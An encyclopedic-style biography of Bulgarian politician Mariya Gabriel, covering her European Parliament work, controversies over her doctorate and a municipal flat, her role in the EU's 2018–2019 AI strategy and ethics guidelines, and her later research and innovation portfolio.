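# Mariya Gabriel: her career in Bulgarian, European and international politics

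## How did Mariya Gabriel become a European commissioner?

Mariya Gabriel (born 20 May 1979) is a Bulgarian politician from GERB, the centre-right party that Boyko Borissov leads. She was a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) from 2009 to 2017 and a European commissioner from 2017 to 2023. As commissioner, she was responsible first for digital policy, when she helped present the EU's first strategy on artificial intelligence, and then for research, education and culture. From June 2023 to April 2024 she was Bulgaria's deputy prime minister and foreign minister. Since March 2026 she has been Assistant Director-General for Communication and Information at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

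Mariya Gabriel spent most of her political career in two EU institutions, the European Commission and the European Parliament. The Commission is the EU's executive, which proposes laws and runs programmes. Each member state nominates one commissioner, and the Commission's president assigns each a policy field. The Parliament is the EU's directly elected assembly. It questions nominees for the Commission, and it amends and adopts laws together with the Council, where the member states' governments meet.

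Gabriel joined the Commission as a mid-term replacement, so Parliament's vote on her was formally an opinion, though a bad result would have been hard to ignore. Under the procedure described in European Sources Online's *Commission President consults the European Parliament on Mariya Gabriel as Commissioner* (2017), the Council appoints a replacement by common accord with the Commission's president, after consulting Parliament. By contrast, when a whole new Commission takes office, Parliament votes on the full team and can reject it.

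### Education, and a doctorate in doubt

*Mariya Gabriel is Bulgaria's Nomination for EU Commissioner*, a report by the Bulgarian public broadcaster BNT, gives the fullest CV from the time of her nomination. Gabriel finished the Petar Beron language school in Kyustendil in 1997 and earned a bachelor's degree in Bulgarian and French philology at Plovdiv University in 2001. She then moved to France and earned a master's degree in comparative politics and international relations from the Institute of Political Studies in Bordeaux in 2003.

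From 2004 to 2008 she was a teaching and research assistant at the Bordeaux institute, where she taught EU decision-making, political sociology and international relations. She also joined two research projects, one on equality at work and the social economy, and the other on parliamentary representation at national and European level. Both projects came up again in 2017, when she had to explain what qualified her to run digital policy.

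BNT gives her birthplace as Gotse Delchev, in south-western Bulgaria. The investigative site Bivol, in *Bulgarian EU Commissioner Nominee Refuses to Disclose Documents on Her Spending*, called the much smaller nearby town of Hadzhidimovo her native town. One may be where the hospital was and the other where her family lived, but that is a guess. Her official biography, the European Commission's *Mariya Gabriel*, gives no birthplace.

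It gives no doctorate either, a more important omission. According to BIRD's *Three Lies of Mariya Gabriel*, an article on another Bulgarian investigative site, she described herself as a doctor of political science in a GERB campaign video in 2009, when she still went by her birth name, Mariya Nedelcheva. BIRD also found an archived French version of her MEP page from 2011 that listed a doctorate, dated 2003 to 2011, from Bordeaux and the Free University of Brussels, on European integration and party systems in Bulgaria, Romania and the Czech Republic. The English version mentioned only doctoral studies. BIRD searched the French state register of defended theses and did not find her.

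The article is openly hostile, and its author edited Bivol until 2020, so the two sites are not independent sources. A gap in a French register would also not rule out a degree awarded by Brussels alone. Still, BNT's CV lists nothing beyond the master's degree, and neither does GSMA's *Mariya Gabriel*, a biography published by the mobile operators' association while she was a commissioner. Gov.pl's *Mariya Gabriel*, a Polish government page, says she completed "PhD studies" at Bordeaux, but that could mean she finished the years of study without a thesis. She probably began a doctorate and did not finish it. If BIRD's quotations are accurate, she overstated it early in her career. Her later official biography does not include the title.

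Gabriel entered politics as a staffer. The news site PubAffairs Bruxelles lists her as GERB's parliamentary secretary in the EPP group in 2008 and 2009. The group brings together members of the European Parliament from the European People's Party, the centre-right European party that includes GERB.

### Eight years in Parliament

She took her own seat in July 2009. In her first term she sat on the agriculture committee, where she worked on the reform of farm subsidies for 2014 to 2020. Biographies tend to associate her more with the directive on women on company boards. The Commission proposed in 2012 that women should hold at least 40% of non-executive board seats in listed companies. Gabriel was then the EPP's coordinator on the Committee on Women's Rights and Gender Equality, a post she held from 2012 to 2014, according to BNT. A coordinator sets the group's line in a committee and negotiates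 with the other groups' coordinators.

Some accounts also call her Parliament's rapporteur on the directive, the member who drafts Parliament's position and negotiates on its behalf. BNT's CV doesn't list this role. When Parliament adopted its position in November 2013, the two rapporteurs were Rodi Kratsa-Tsagaropoulou of the EPP and Evelyn Regner of the Social Democrats, and Gabriel was the EPP's coordinator. The proposal then stalled in the Council for years and became law in 2022, long after she had left Parliament.

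In her second term, Gabriel sat on Parliament's civil liberties committee, which deals with borders and migration, and became rapporteur on visa-free travel for Ukrainians, responsible for drafting Parliament's position. The waiver lets Ukrainians with biometric passports visit the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free zone, for up to 90 days in any 180 without a visa. Parliament backed it in April 2017 and the Council followed in May, within days of her nomination to the Commission. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, drawing on Politico, said she was best known for her work on visa policy and foreign affairs.

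She also led two of the EU's election observation missions, which MEPs usually head. The first went to the Democratic Republic of Congo for the 2011 presidential and parliamentary elections. The authorities declared the incumbent president, Joseph Kabila, the winner, and the EU observers criticised the lack of transparency in the handling of results. In Gabon in 2016, the official count gave President Ali Bongo a lead of fewer than 6,000 votes. Gabriel's mission publicly questioned the count, citing an anomaly in Bongo's home province, Haut-Ogooué, where official turnout was above 99%. The observers had no power over the result, and Gabon's Constitutional Court upheld Bongo's victory.

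Meanwhile she rose within the EPP. EPP Women elected her a vice-president in October 2012. After her re-election in 2014 she became head of the EPP group's Bulgarian delegation and a vice-president of the group, responsible for relations with Mediterranean countries. By 2017, according to EUobserver's *Bulgaria nominates EU figure for commissioner*, people in Brussels regarded her as the highest-ranking Bulgarian in the Parliament.

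### How the digital post came free

The vacancy arose when Kristalina Georgieva, Bulgaria's commissioner and the Commission's vice-president for budget and human resources, left for the World Bank at the end of 2016. Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, moved Günther Oettinger, the German digital commissioner, into the budget post. Andrus Ansip, the Estonian vice-president in charge of the EU's digital single market, covered Oettinger's old duties from January. This left the digital economy and society portfolio for Georgieva's successor.

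Bulgaria did not name that successor until 10 May 2017, when the cabinet chose Gabriel at its first regular meeting after Borissov's third government took office. Juncker interviewed her on 16 May and announced the same day that he intended to give her the digital portfolio. He also confirmed that she had the competence the EU treaty requires of a commissioner, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *President Juncker consults the European Parliament on Mariya Gabriel as Commissioner*.

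Gabriel's job was narrower than its title suggested, because she would work on projects coordinated by Ansip and another vice-president, Jyrki Katainen, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament endorses Mariya Gabriel as Commissioner for Digital Economy and Society*. She would also inherit a lot of unfinished legislation on telecoms, copyright, audiovisual media and geo-blocking, the practice of refusing online customers because of where they live. The Commission had little more than two years left in its term.

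### The hearing and the vote

Gabriel was not a technology specialist, and UNIAN noted that she had little known experience of the sector. Parliament's questionnaire before the hearing included the standard question about relevant qualifications. In *Besvarelser af spørgeskemaet fra Europa-Parlamentet til den indstillede kommissær*, the Danish version of her written answers, Gabriel cited the two research projects from her Bordeaux years. She also argued that digital policy cuts across the work of many committees, on civil liberties, women in technology, rural internet coverage and Europe's place in the world. She had contributed to that work as an MEP, so she felt she had long worked close to the subject. She gave much the same answer in person. Bulgarian National Radio's *Mariya Gabriel hearing begins at European Parliament* reported that she stressed the two projects and her time on the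 agriculture committee.

The industry and culture committees held the hearing on 20 June 2017, with three other committees taking part. MEPs do not seem to have pressed her on her background. The committees' evaluation letter (European Parliament, 2017) summarises her answers under sixteen headings, from radio spectrum to the television channel Euronews, none of which is about a lack of digital experience.

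Gabriel's answers at her European Parliament hearing mostly followed existing Commission policy. She promised to review the EU's cybersecurity strategy, opposed rules that force companies to store data in a particular country, and warned against over-regulating online platforms, where she saw a role for self-regulation. She said she would work for European technical leadership in big data, supercomputers and artificial intelligence. When an MEP asked whether she would work to create a European search engine, she replied that she would rather build conditions in which citizens and small businesses could develop, according to The Sofia Globe's *At European Parliament hearing, Bulgarian European Commissioner-designate Maria Gabriel lists priorities*.

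She had more trouble with encryption. She wanted it to have no back doors (built-in ways around it), but she also accepted lawful access to encrypted information under very strict conditions. The committees' letter includes no explanation from her of how investigators would get that access without back doors. SC Media's *New EU digital commissioner fails to clarify position on encryption* criticized her for leaving her position unclear, which seems fair.

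Gabriel's answers on copyright also drew criticism. The legal affairs committee thought her explanation of how the copyright proposal fitted with existing e-commerce law was not entirely clear, but judged her fit for the post. Martina Michels, a German MEP from the left-wing group GUE/NGL, called her "very weak and evasive" on copyright and museums, but rated her far above Oettinger. Michels's Portuguese colleague Marisa Matias, who had worked with Gabriel on relations with the Middle East, expected her to be open to every group and to follow the Commission's line. The Social Democrats (S&D), a larger group, said she had a good grasp of the major files and backed her.

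Reporters found Gabriel's parliamentary hearing rather gentle. EUobserver's *Bulgarian commissioner fields easy questions at MEP hearing* said she "sailed through", and Agence Europe's *Gabriel comes through hearing without much risk-taking* reported that she repeated the Commission's line and promised dialogue on unresolved issues. She was an outgoing MEP from Parliament's largest group, and several members used their time to praise her record. The coordinators of the industry and internal market committees unanimously found her qualified.

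On 4 July 2017 Parliament approved her in a secret ballot by 517 votes to 77, with 89 abstentions. Her term was to run until 31 October 2019, the end of Juncker's Commission, according to the European Parliament's *Appointment of Mariya Gabriel (BG) as Member of the Commission* (2017). Jeliazkov reported for the Bulgarian news agency BTA, in *Bulgaria's Mariya Gabriel Takes Oath as New EU Commissioner*, that she took up the post on 7 July and swore the oath in Luxembourg on 14 September.

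### The municipal flat

While Gabriel was a nominee, Bivol and the magazine A-Specto reported that she had rented a flat of more than 100 square metres in an expensive part of Sofia from a company owned by the municipality, which GERB controlled. The rent was 400 leva a month, about €200, while press reports put the market rent at around €800. The rental did not come up at her hearing.

Nobody disputes that Gabriel rented the flat, only how long she kept it and whether she should have declared it. She told A-Specto that she had asked the municipality for help to store her belongings. GERB's press office said she left in May 2013. The site Bivol alleged in *EP Petitions Committee “Passes” Mariya Gabriel’s “Storage” to College Dominated by GERB* that she went on using the flat, arguing that she paid its electricity bills until May 2017. Paying the bills is evidence of use but doesn't prove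 that the tenancy continued. At a discount of roughly €600 a month, a tenancy from October 2010 to May 2013 would have saved her nearly €20,000, and one lasting until May 2017 would have saved her close to the €50,000 that Bivol estimated.

Bivol also reported that she had not declared the cheap rent to Parliament in 2012, although the rules required it. Other press reports said it was also missing from her 2014 declaration and from the one she filed as a nominee for the Commission. Daniel Freund of the anti-corruption group Transparency International told Politico that a flat below market value counts as a benefit in kind, and that an MEP who fails to declare one breaks Parliament's code of conduct. Only Parliament could find her in breach, and according to Bivol its president, Antonio Tajani of the EPP, declined to refer the case to the advisory committee that examines such breaches.

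A petition with 1,557 signatures then asked Parliament to investigate. The petitions committee decided that it had no authority over the matter and passed the petition to the quaestors, five MEPs who oversee members' administrative and financial affairs. Their chairman at the time was Andrey Kovachev, himself a GERB politician. BIRD's *Maria Gabriel wants to be Assistant Director-General of UNESCO* (2026), which revisits the affair, mentions no decision by the quaestors.

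Bulgaria's anti-corruption commission made the official decision after Gabriel had joined the European Commission. It found that she signed the contract on 1 October 2010 and gave notice on 11 April 2012, more than a year before the departure date that GERB had given. Novinite's *Bulgaria's Anti-corruption Commission Terminates Proceedings Against EU Commissioner Mariya Gabriel* reported that the anti-corruption commission then closed the case on 26 June because an MEP did not hold public office under the Bulgarian law on conflicts of interest. On that reasoning, it did not need to decide whether the low rent was a favour.

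## What did she do as digital commissioner, and what was her part in the EU's first AI policy?

Gabriel was commissioner for the digital economy and society from July 2017 to the end of November 2019, a month longer than planned because the next Commission took office late. She shared responsibility for digital policy with Vice-President Andrus Ansip, who ranked above her, and commissioners adopt policy papers and draft laws jointly. Ansip tended to present the big announcements. LINO's *Artificial intelligence*, a copy of the Commission's press release on its AI strategy of April 2018, quotes only Ansip. He also gave the press conference on the follow-up plan that December, while Gabriel supplied a statement, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Member States and Commission to work together to boost artificial intelligence*.

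Gabriel mostly oversaw the work on AI policy and argued for it in public. DG Connect, the Commission's digital department, reported to her and supported the outside experts who wrote the ethics guidelines. AI was on the EU's agenda before she had much chance to put it there. The Commission had singled it out in a May 2017 review of digital policy, while she was still a nominee, and in October 2017 the EU's national leaders asked for a European approach.

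AI was only one of her files. By June 2018 the Commission had presented 29 proposals for the digital single market, as she said in The Parliament Magazine's *The future of Europe and of the world is inevitably digital*. The four she had inherited, on telecoms, copyright, audiovisual media and geo-blocking, all became law before she left. So did the Cybersecurity Act and a regulation against national rules that keep data in one country, rules she had opposed at her hearing. She secured a voluntary code on online disinformation, which Facebook, Google and Twitter signed in 2018. The Commission later found that the companies applied it unevenly, and a stricter code followed in 2022. A joint EU supercomputing body began work in 2018 and chose eight sites the next year, including Sofia, where a supercomputer started up in 2021. Her public Wi-Fi scheme cancelled its first call for applications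 because of a software fault, but later awarded €15,000 vouchers to more than 8,000 municipalities.

### The declaration and the strategy

The first public step on AI was a declaration of cooperation, which 24 member states and Norway signed in Brussels on 10 April 2018. Agence Europe's *Declaration by EU28 and Norway to boost artificial intelligence* lists Croatia, Cyprus, Greece and Romania as absent, although its headline wrongly implies that all 28 member states signed. A Commission official said Cyprus, Greece and Romania were absent for procedural reasons. All the member states had signed by December.

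The declaration committed governments to fairly modest steps, such as opening up more public-sector data and helping to build a network of centres where small firms can get advice on digital technology. When reporters asked Gabriel about disagreements during the drafting, she replied that convergence had prevailed and that any differences were to Europe's advantage. She also announced the three themes of the coming strategy.

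The Commission adopted that strategy on 25 April. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018) is a communication, a policy paper that creates no legal duties. It has three aims:

- more investment in AI, and wider use of it by companies and public bodies;
- preparation for social and economic change, mainly through education, retraining and social protection;
- an ethical and legal framework based on the EU's values and its Charter of Fundamental Rights.

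For the third aim, the Commission promised ethics guidelines by the end of 2018 and guidance on product liability by mid-2019. It did not propose a law on AI, arguing that existing rules, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect a month later, already gave Europe a strong base.

The Commission's choice of figures shows that it was worried about competition. It cited private investment in AI in 2016 of €2.4 billion to €3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €6.5 billion to €9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1 billion to €18.6 billion in North America.

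In December 2018 the Commission and the member states turned the strategy into a list of about 70 actions. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) encouraged every member state to have a national AI strategy, or something equivalent, by mid-2019. Finland, France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom already had one. Others were drafting theirs or had included AI in a broader digital strategy. The plan did not name Bulgaria, Gabriel's own country, in any of these groups.

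### €20 billion, mostly other people's money

The Commission estimated that companies and governments in the EU had spent €4 billion to €5 billion on AI research and development in 2017, and wanted at least €20 billion "by the end of 2020". Gabriel made clear in her 2018 essay *AI Strategy for Europe* that this was a total for three years. It works out at about €7 billion a year.

The Commission put in about €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020 from Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time. That was 70% more than before, but less than a tenth of the target. The Commission expected its existing partnerships with industry to add €2.5 billion. It could only encourage national governments and companies to provide the remaining €16 billion or so.

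From 2021 the target became €20 billion a year, but the Commission defined it inconsistently. Gabriel's essay gives it as an annual average for the decade, while the coordinated plan gives it as a level to reach gradually over the decade, which is a much easier target. According to *The Ethics Guidelines*, an account by FERMA, the European federation of risk managers, she proposed €20 billion annually for 2021 to 2027 at a conference in June 2019, using two new EU programmes. Those programmes could only have supplied far less than this, as the Commission planned for them to give AI about €1 billion a year between them.

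Horizon Europe was the successor to Horizon 2020. The other programme, Digital Europe, was meant to put technology into use rather than fund research. The Commission proposed €9.2 billion for it, including €2.5 billion for AI, which would go mainly to testing facilities and data platforms. Parliament and the Council adopted the programme in 2021 with a smaller budget of about €7.6 billion, including €2.1 billion for AI.

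The EU probably reached its first target. The Commission's research centre later estimated AI investment in the EU at €7.9 billion to €9 billion in 2019, already above the pace needed to reach the target, though the estimate included items such as training and equipment and so is not directly comparable with the 2017 baseline. But the European Court of Auditors found in 2024 that the gap in AI investment between the United States and the EU had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020. By that measure, the strategy failed to secure Europe a place among the global leaders, which Gabriel's essay had called "of crucial importance".

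### The experts and their guidelines

The Commission left the ethics of AI to an outside group, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. On 14 June 2018 it appointed the group's 52 members, who came from universities, companies and civil society, from nearly 500 applicants. It also launched the European AI Alliance, an online forum that anyone could join to discuss AI policy and comment on the group's drafts. The European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018) quotes Gabriel on the need to involve "all actors". The Alliance had more than 1,350 members by September and over 2,700 the following April.

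The group's job was to write ethics guidelines and recommend policies and investments. It published a first draft of the guidelines in December 2018, received over 500 comments, and finished them in March 2019. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group from inside the Commission, described the process in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Nine months was very short for such a large group, which had no time to test the most practical part, a checklist for developers, before publication.

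The final version appeared on 8 April 2019. The experts started from the premise that trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. They drew four principles from fundamental rights (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability). From these they derived seven requirements: human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fair treatment of different people, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The checklist turns each requirement into questions that a developer or user can answer about a particular system.

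How strictly the guidelines should be applied depends on what could go wrong. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), its formal response to the guidelines, illustrates this by contrasting an AI system that recommends the wrong book with one that misdiagnoses a cancer. The Commission supported the seven requirements and invited organisations to test the checklist from June. The guidelines were voluntary and created no new legal obligations.

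On 26 June 2019, Gabriel opened the first assembly of the AI Alliance in Brussels, where the test phase began and the group presented its policy recommendations. The question of binding rules was still open. The European Commission's programme for the day included a workshop on the legal framework titled "50 shades of (self?)-regulation", and FERMA had the impression that the Commission intended to be cautious.

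### What she said about AI

Gabriel's favourite phrase was "human in command". She used it in March 2018 at the Mobile World Congress, the telecoms industry's trade fair in Barcelona, and again in her essay. In Barcelona she was talking about digitalisation as a whole. She said in Euronews' *EU Commissioner Mariya Gabriel calls for a "humans in command" approach* that there was a risk and "a dark side", but that Europe could succeed if it kept a human face on the change. She did not coin the phrase; the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, had called for a human-in-command approach to AI in 2017. In a press release carried by WiredGov, *The EU cannot forget its values while developing artificial intelligence*, the committee claimed that the Commission's strategy largely mirrored its own proposals.

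She also spoke with urgency about competition. At the committee's AI summit in June 2018, she said that Europe needed to lead the technological revolution but was behind the United States and China. She argued that Europe's values would help it catch up. VPH Institute's *The ethical and economic impact of Artificial Intelligence* reports a speech that September in which she called for pooled investment and for AI "with citizens at the heart". Ansip made the best-known version of the argument, that ethical AI could become a competitive advantage. At the launch of the guidelines, according to UCC's *EU launches next steps in building trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel spoke of "a solid foundation based on EU values". Meyer's (2019) Fortune article *Europe Thinks Ethics Is the Key to Winning the A.I. Race* reported the same day that not everybody in the industry believed that ethics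 would sell.

In her essay, Gabriel also hoped that European guidelines and standards would become "a worldwide reference", as she thought Europe's data protection rules had. This came partly true. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, the group of major economies, adopted guidelines on AI, but took them from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Gasparotti (2019) compared the two sets in *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the German think tank cep, and found no major difference in substance, but judged the EU's clearer and more detailed.

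Most of the risks she named were already familiar from social media. She described them most fully in a speech in The Hague on 19 June 2019, which survives as a live transcript, Gabriel (2019), in *Keynote 01 2019*. She asked whether Europeans wanted a society where digital companies manipulate people with AI and big data, or one that gets children addicted. She also spoke of lost trust, weak privacy and platforms that had become gatekeepers. Neither the speech nor the essay mentions AI causing a catastrophe or escaping human control. The phrase "human in command" comes closest, but she never explained how humans could lose command.

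Her position on regulation had changed. At her hearing in 2017, she had seen a role for self-regulation by online platforms. In The Hague, she said that self-regulation of the internet "has clear limits", citing misuse of personal data, illegal content and false information, and that internet regulation was only beginning. Yet in the same speech she presented the expert group as a model of "soft governance" and its guidelines as a great result. By then, one of the experts had been criticising the guidelines in the press for two months.

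### The missing red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was responsible, with a colleague from the online retailer Zalando, for drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI. Industry members then pressed for the term to be removed, and the final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". The German research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published the article in English, which helped the criticism reach a wider audience.

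Metzinger had already complained at the European Parliament in March, before the guidelines were published. His slides, Metzinger (2019), call them "strongly industry-dominated". Three years later he gave more detail in EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022). He said the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, had told him to remove any reference to non-negotiable uses, and that industry representatives had threatened to leave if the word stayed in. Several of the people on the other side did not answer reporters' questions.

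Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry representatives, including lobbyists, among the group's 52 members, and only four experts in ethics. EUobserver also counted 26 but put the group's total at 56. It reported that, according to internal documents, the Commission had first planned for fewer corporate members and more from civil society. This criticism comes closest to Gabriel, because the Commission chose the members and her department ran the group. Metzinger criticised the group and the way it worked, and neither article mentions her.

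A passage on long-term risks was also cut, but industry doesn't seem to have been the main cause. Metzinger and others had wanted to warn about systems that might one day become independent of humans, become conscious, or develop a morality of their own. Metzinger thought this very unlikely but not something to ignore. Klöver and Fanta reported that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the passage stayed. Smuha's account fits with this. She wrote that the group argued about artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that could learn any intellectual task a human can, until the last hour of its last meeting, and that the split was not between industry and its critics. Only a footnote remained, recording that some members took such risks seriously and many others found them unrealistic.

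Metzinger's broader charge was "ethics washing", the use of ethical debate to delay laws. In a newspaper article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He thought the idea of trustworthy AI was nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy. But in the same article he described the result as the best in the world on the subject, and said that the United States and China had nothing comparable. He repeated this mixed verdict elsewhere, including in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation*. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with him on text that the group did not use, shared both the disappointment and the praise in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019).

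In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the industry association's director, called the result a breakthrough because the group that produced it was so diverse. She was not a neutral judge, as she had helped lead the work on the checklist. Another member of the group, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, had named her as a driving force behind the removal of the red lines.

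Smuha's defence is more substantial, though she too had a stake in the outcome. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so she thought it misplaced to blame the experts for delivering them. The group worked by consensus, and every member could attach a dissenting opinion, but none did. She also pointed out that the text is somewhat firmer than its critics suggested. Under the guidelines, some rights, such as human dignity, cannot be traded off, and where no ethically acceptable compromise exists, the use of the system "should not proceed in that form". The document still lists covert AI, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons as critical concerns.

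Smuha's point about consensus is weaker than it looks, because a group that wants everyone's signature gives a lot of power to any member who threatens to leave. According to the critics, members used that power over both the red lines and the long-term risks. Smuha's point about what came next is stronger. In June 2019 the same 52 people recommended that the EU explore binding rules for the critical concerns, and consider compulsory audits and checks before release for AI with a significant impact on people's lives. But Molavi Vasse'i (2019), in *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a reply to Smuha in the same law journal, saw the guidelines as a way of putting off effective law enforcement.

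### From guidelines to the AI Act

If the guidelines were meant to delay legislation, they did not delay it for long. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's next president, promised to propose AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. By October Gabriel was due to speak on progress towards it, according to Forum Europe's *Commissioner-designate Mariya Gabriel to open the 2nd Annual European Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2019). But she soon moved to research and education, and Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president with authority over her, took the lead on AI rules, as Science|Business' *Vestager promises Europe will go its own way on artificial intelligence rules* reported.

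The 100 days produced only a discussion paper, in February 2020, which disappointed many of the experts, according to two of them in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. EUobserver found five of the seven requirements in the proposal; the Commission considered environmental and social well-being too vague for a law. The Act also includes some of Metzinger's red lines. It prohibits social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition, though it exempts military AI.

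Parliament adopted the Act in March 2024, and its prohibitions have applied since February 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. DigitalEurope has been defending a plan to move the rules for AI in products into the laws for each sector, according to CADE's *New DIGITALEUROPE paper responds to criticism of AI Act Annex I changes*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models for breaking the Act.

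## What did she do as commissioner for research, education and culture?

When the next Commission took office on 1 December 2019, Gabriel became responsible for research, innovation, education, culture, youth and sport, a post that combined the work of two earlier commissioners. Thierry Breton, the French commissioner for the internal market, took over her old department, DG Connect, and shared AI policy with Vestager.

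In *Mission letter*, president-elect Ursula von der Leyen (2019) asked Gabriel to get the Horizon Europe research programme agreed and running, support a tripling of the Erasmus+ exchange programme, and update the EU's plan for digital education. Gabriel would work under the guidance of Vestager on research and of another vice-president, Margaritis Schinas, on education.

The title first announced for Gabriel's post was "Innovation and Youth", which did not mention research or education. Eight particle physicists published an open letter in protest, which attracted about 13,600 signatories, including 19 Nobel laureates, according to CERN Courier's *Particle physicists challenge EC rebranding* (2019). The Commission at first renamed three other portfolios but not Gabriel's. On 27 November von der Leyen agreed to rename the post "Innovation, Research, Culture, Education and Youth". This changed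 only the title, since the tasks had covered research and education from the start.

### Horizon Europe and the pandemic

Horizon Europe, which runs from 2021 to 2027 with a budget of €95.5 billion, was the EU's largest research programme to date. Gabriel had little to do with its design, because the Commission had proposed it in 2018 under her predecessor, Carlos Moedas, and Parliament and the Council had settled most of its content by April 2019. Research Professional News, a news service for universities and funders, judged that she arrived too late to influence it much but called its launch in February 2021 a big legacy. In a Commission consultation that closed in early 2023, researchers complained that the programme was unbalanced, too complicated and too open to political influence.

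Erasmus+ did not triple. It received €26.2 billion for the same seven years, against about €14.7 billion for the seven before.

Covid-19 reached Europe weeks after Gabriel started. She moved money from Horizon 2020, the EU research programme then in its last year, into emergency research. Under the first call, 18 projects received about €48 million, and in May 2020 the Commission pledged €1 billion from the programme. A profile published by the IET, a British engineering institution, also credits her with coordinating efforts to fund vaccine research and set up the EU's health emergency authority.

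The first big policy of her own was a relaunch of the European Research Area, a project dating from 2000 to let researchers and knowledge move around the EU as freely as goods. The plan of September 2020 called on countries with below-average research spending to raise it by 50% in five years. The member states agreed a non-binding pact in 2021. Jean Chambaz, the president of the League of European Research Universities (LERU), saw "no added value" in the draft. University leaders also complained in Research Professional News' *Consultations with research groups have been “ad hoc, incoherent and opaque”* that the draft did not effectively reconfirm the EU's old target of spending 3% of GDP on research and development. The EU spent about 2.2% in both 2019 and 2022, so the relaunch had not yet visibly changed the total.

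### Start-ups that could not get their money

The European Innovation Council (EIC) was the worst problem of her term. It is the part of Horizon Europe that backs young companies whose technology is too risky for most private investors, and it has a budget of about €10 billion over seven years. Its main scheme, the Accelerator, can give a company a grant and also buy a stake in it. The EIC began as a pilot in 2018 and fully launched in March 2021.

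That year the Commission concluded that it did not have the expertise to manage stakes in hundreds of companies. Some officials also feared for its reputation if the companies failed. The Commission decided to hand management of the stakes to the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender. Member states hesitated before agreeing in February 2022, and the Commission's departments then kept arguing about the terms. The budget department was wary of the risk, while the research department, which supported Gabriel, had more ambitious plans for the scheme.

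The delays affected all 102 companies that won funding in 2021, according to Science|Business' *MEPs to vote on withholding €811M funding from the European Innovation Accelerator* (2022). By September 2022, only one had received its equity investment. The Commission also held up grants to companies that had asked for both a grant and equity. A French firm of about 20 people, quoted in Science|Business' *EU start-ups in limbo as Commission dithers over European Innovation Council equity* (2022), had started its project without the money and feared having to let staff go. It had emailed three commissioners but received only boilerplate replies. Earlier that year, Gabriel had said that the EIC was on track to become Europe's "unicorn factory", referring to start-ups worth more than $1 billion.

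Much of the pressure came from Gabriel's own political family. Christian Ehler, a German MEP from the EPP, proposed withholding €811 million of the EIC's 2023 budget until the Commission sorted out the fund. He also said the affair should be a resigning matter for commissioners, according to Research Professional News' *Christian Ehler says “ridiculous” European Innovation Council situation should be a resigning* matter. Mark Ferguson, interim chair of the EIC's advisory board, called the wait "unacceptable" in Science|Business' *European Innovation Council Board joins call on the Commission* (2022), but opposed withholding the money because that would hurt the companies that were waiting.

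The Commission found a solution at the end of September 2022, when it appointed an outside manager to take the investment decisions for the 139 companies selected by then, according to the European Innovation Council (2022). On 17 November Gabriel announced the first 35 decisions, worth €190 million. Parliament still passed a critical resolution by 592 votes to 19, and in 2023 the EIC had to apologise for another round of late grants.

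It is hard to say from outside how much of this was Gabriel's fault. Parliament's draft report blamed it entirely on conflicts between Commission departments, and Ehler looked to Johannes Hahn, the budget commissioner, to break the deadlock. But the EIC was one of the tasks in her mission letter, and for more than a year she did not manage to get the money paid out. The fund has since recovered. The European Innovation Council's *EIC Impact Report 2026* (2026) puts its investment at €6.5 billion and the money raised by the companies it backs at €15.5 billion. Those are the EIC's own figures, and some of the companies would surely have found investors without it.

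### The innovation agenda

On 5 July 2022, during the dispute, the Commission adopted Gabriel's New European Innovation Agenda. It focused on "deep tech", meaning products based on new science that need a lot of capital before they earn anything. Its 25 actions included easier rules for listing companies on stock markets, supervised trials of new technology under relaxed regulation, and training for a million people. The Commission estimated that its initiatives could attract €45 billion of private investment.

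A few days earlier, Gabriel had warned that without quick action by founders and innovators, the agenda would be "a beautiful document with a lot of wishes" and the Commission would start preparing a new one in three years, according to Science|Business' *Gabriel reveals five pillars of the European Innovation Agenda* (2022). By March 2024, the Commission had completed 13 of the actions and was working on the other 12, according to its *European Innovation Agenda on the move* (2024). It adopted a new strategy for start-ups in May 2025, just under three years after her warning.

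How far the training target was met depends on who is counted. The European Institute of Innovation and Technology, the EU body in charge of it, announced in June 2025 that it had reached one million people. These learners were school pupils, students and professionals (EIT, 2025), not a million deep-tech specialists. In *Why is the EU's new innovation agenda near silent on universities?*, Jan Palmowski (2022) had pointed out that the institute supported only about 3,800 graduates the year before, and asked how substantial the training would be.

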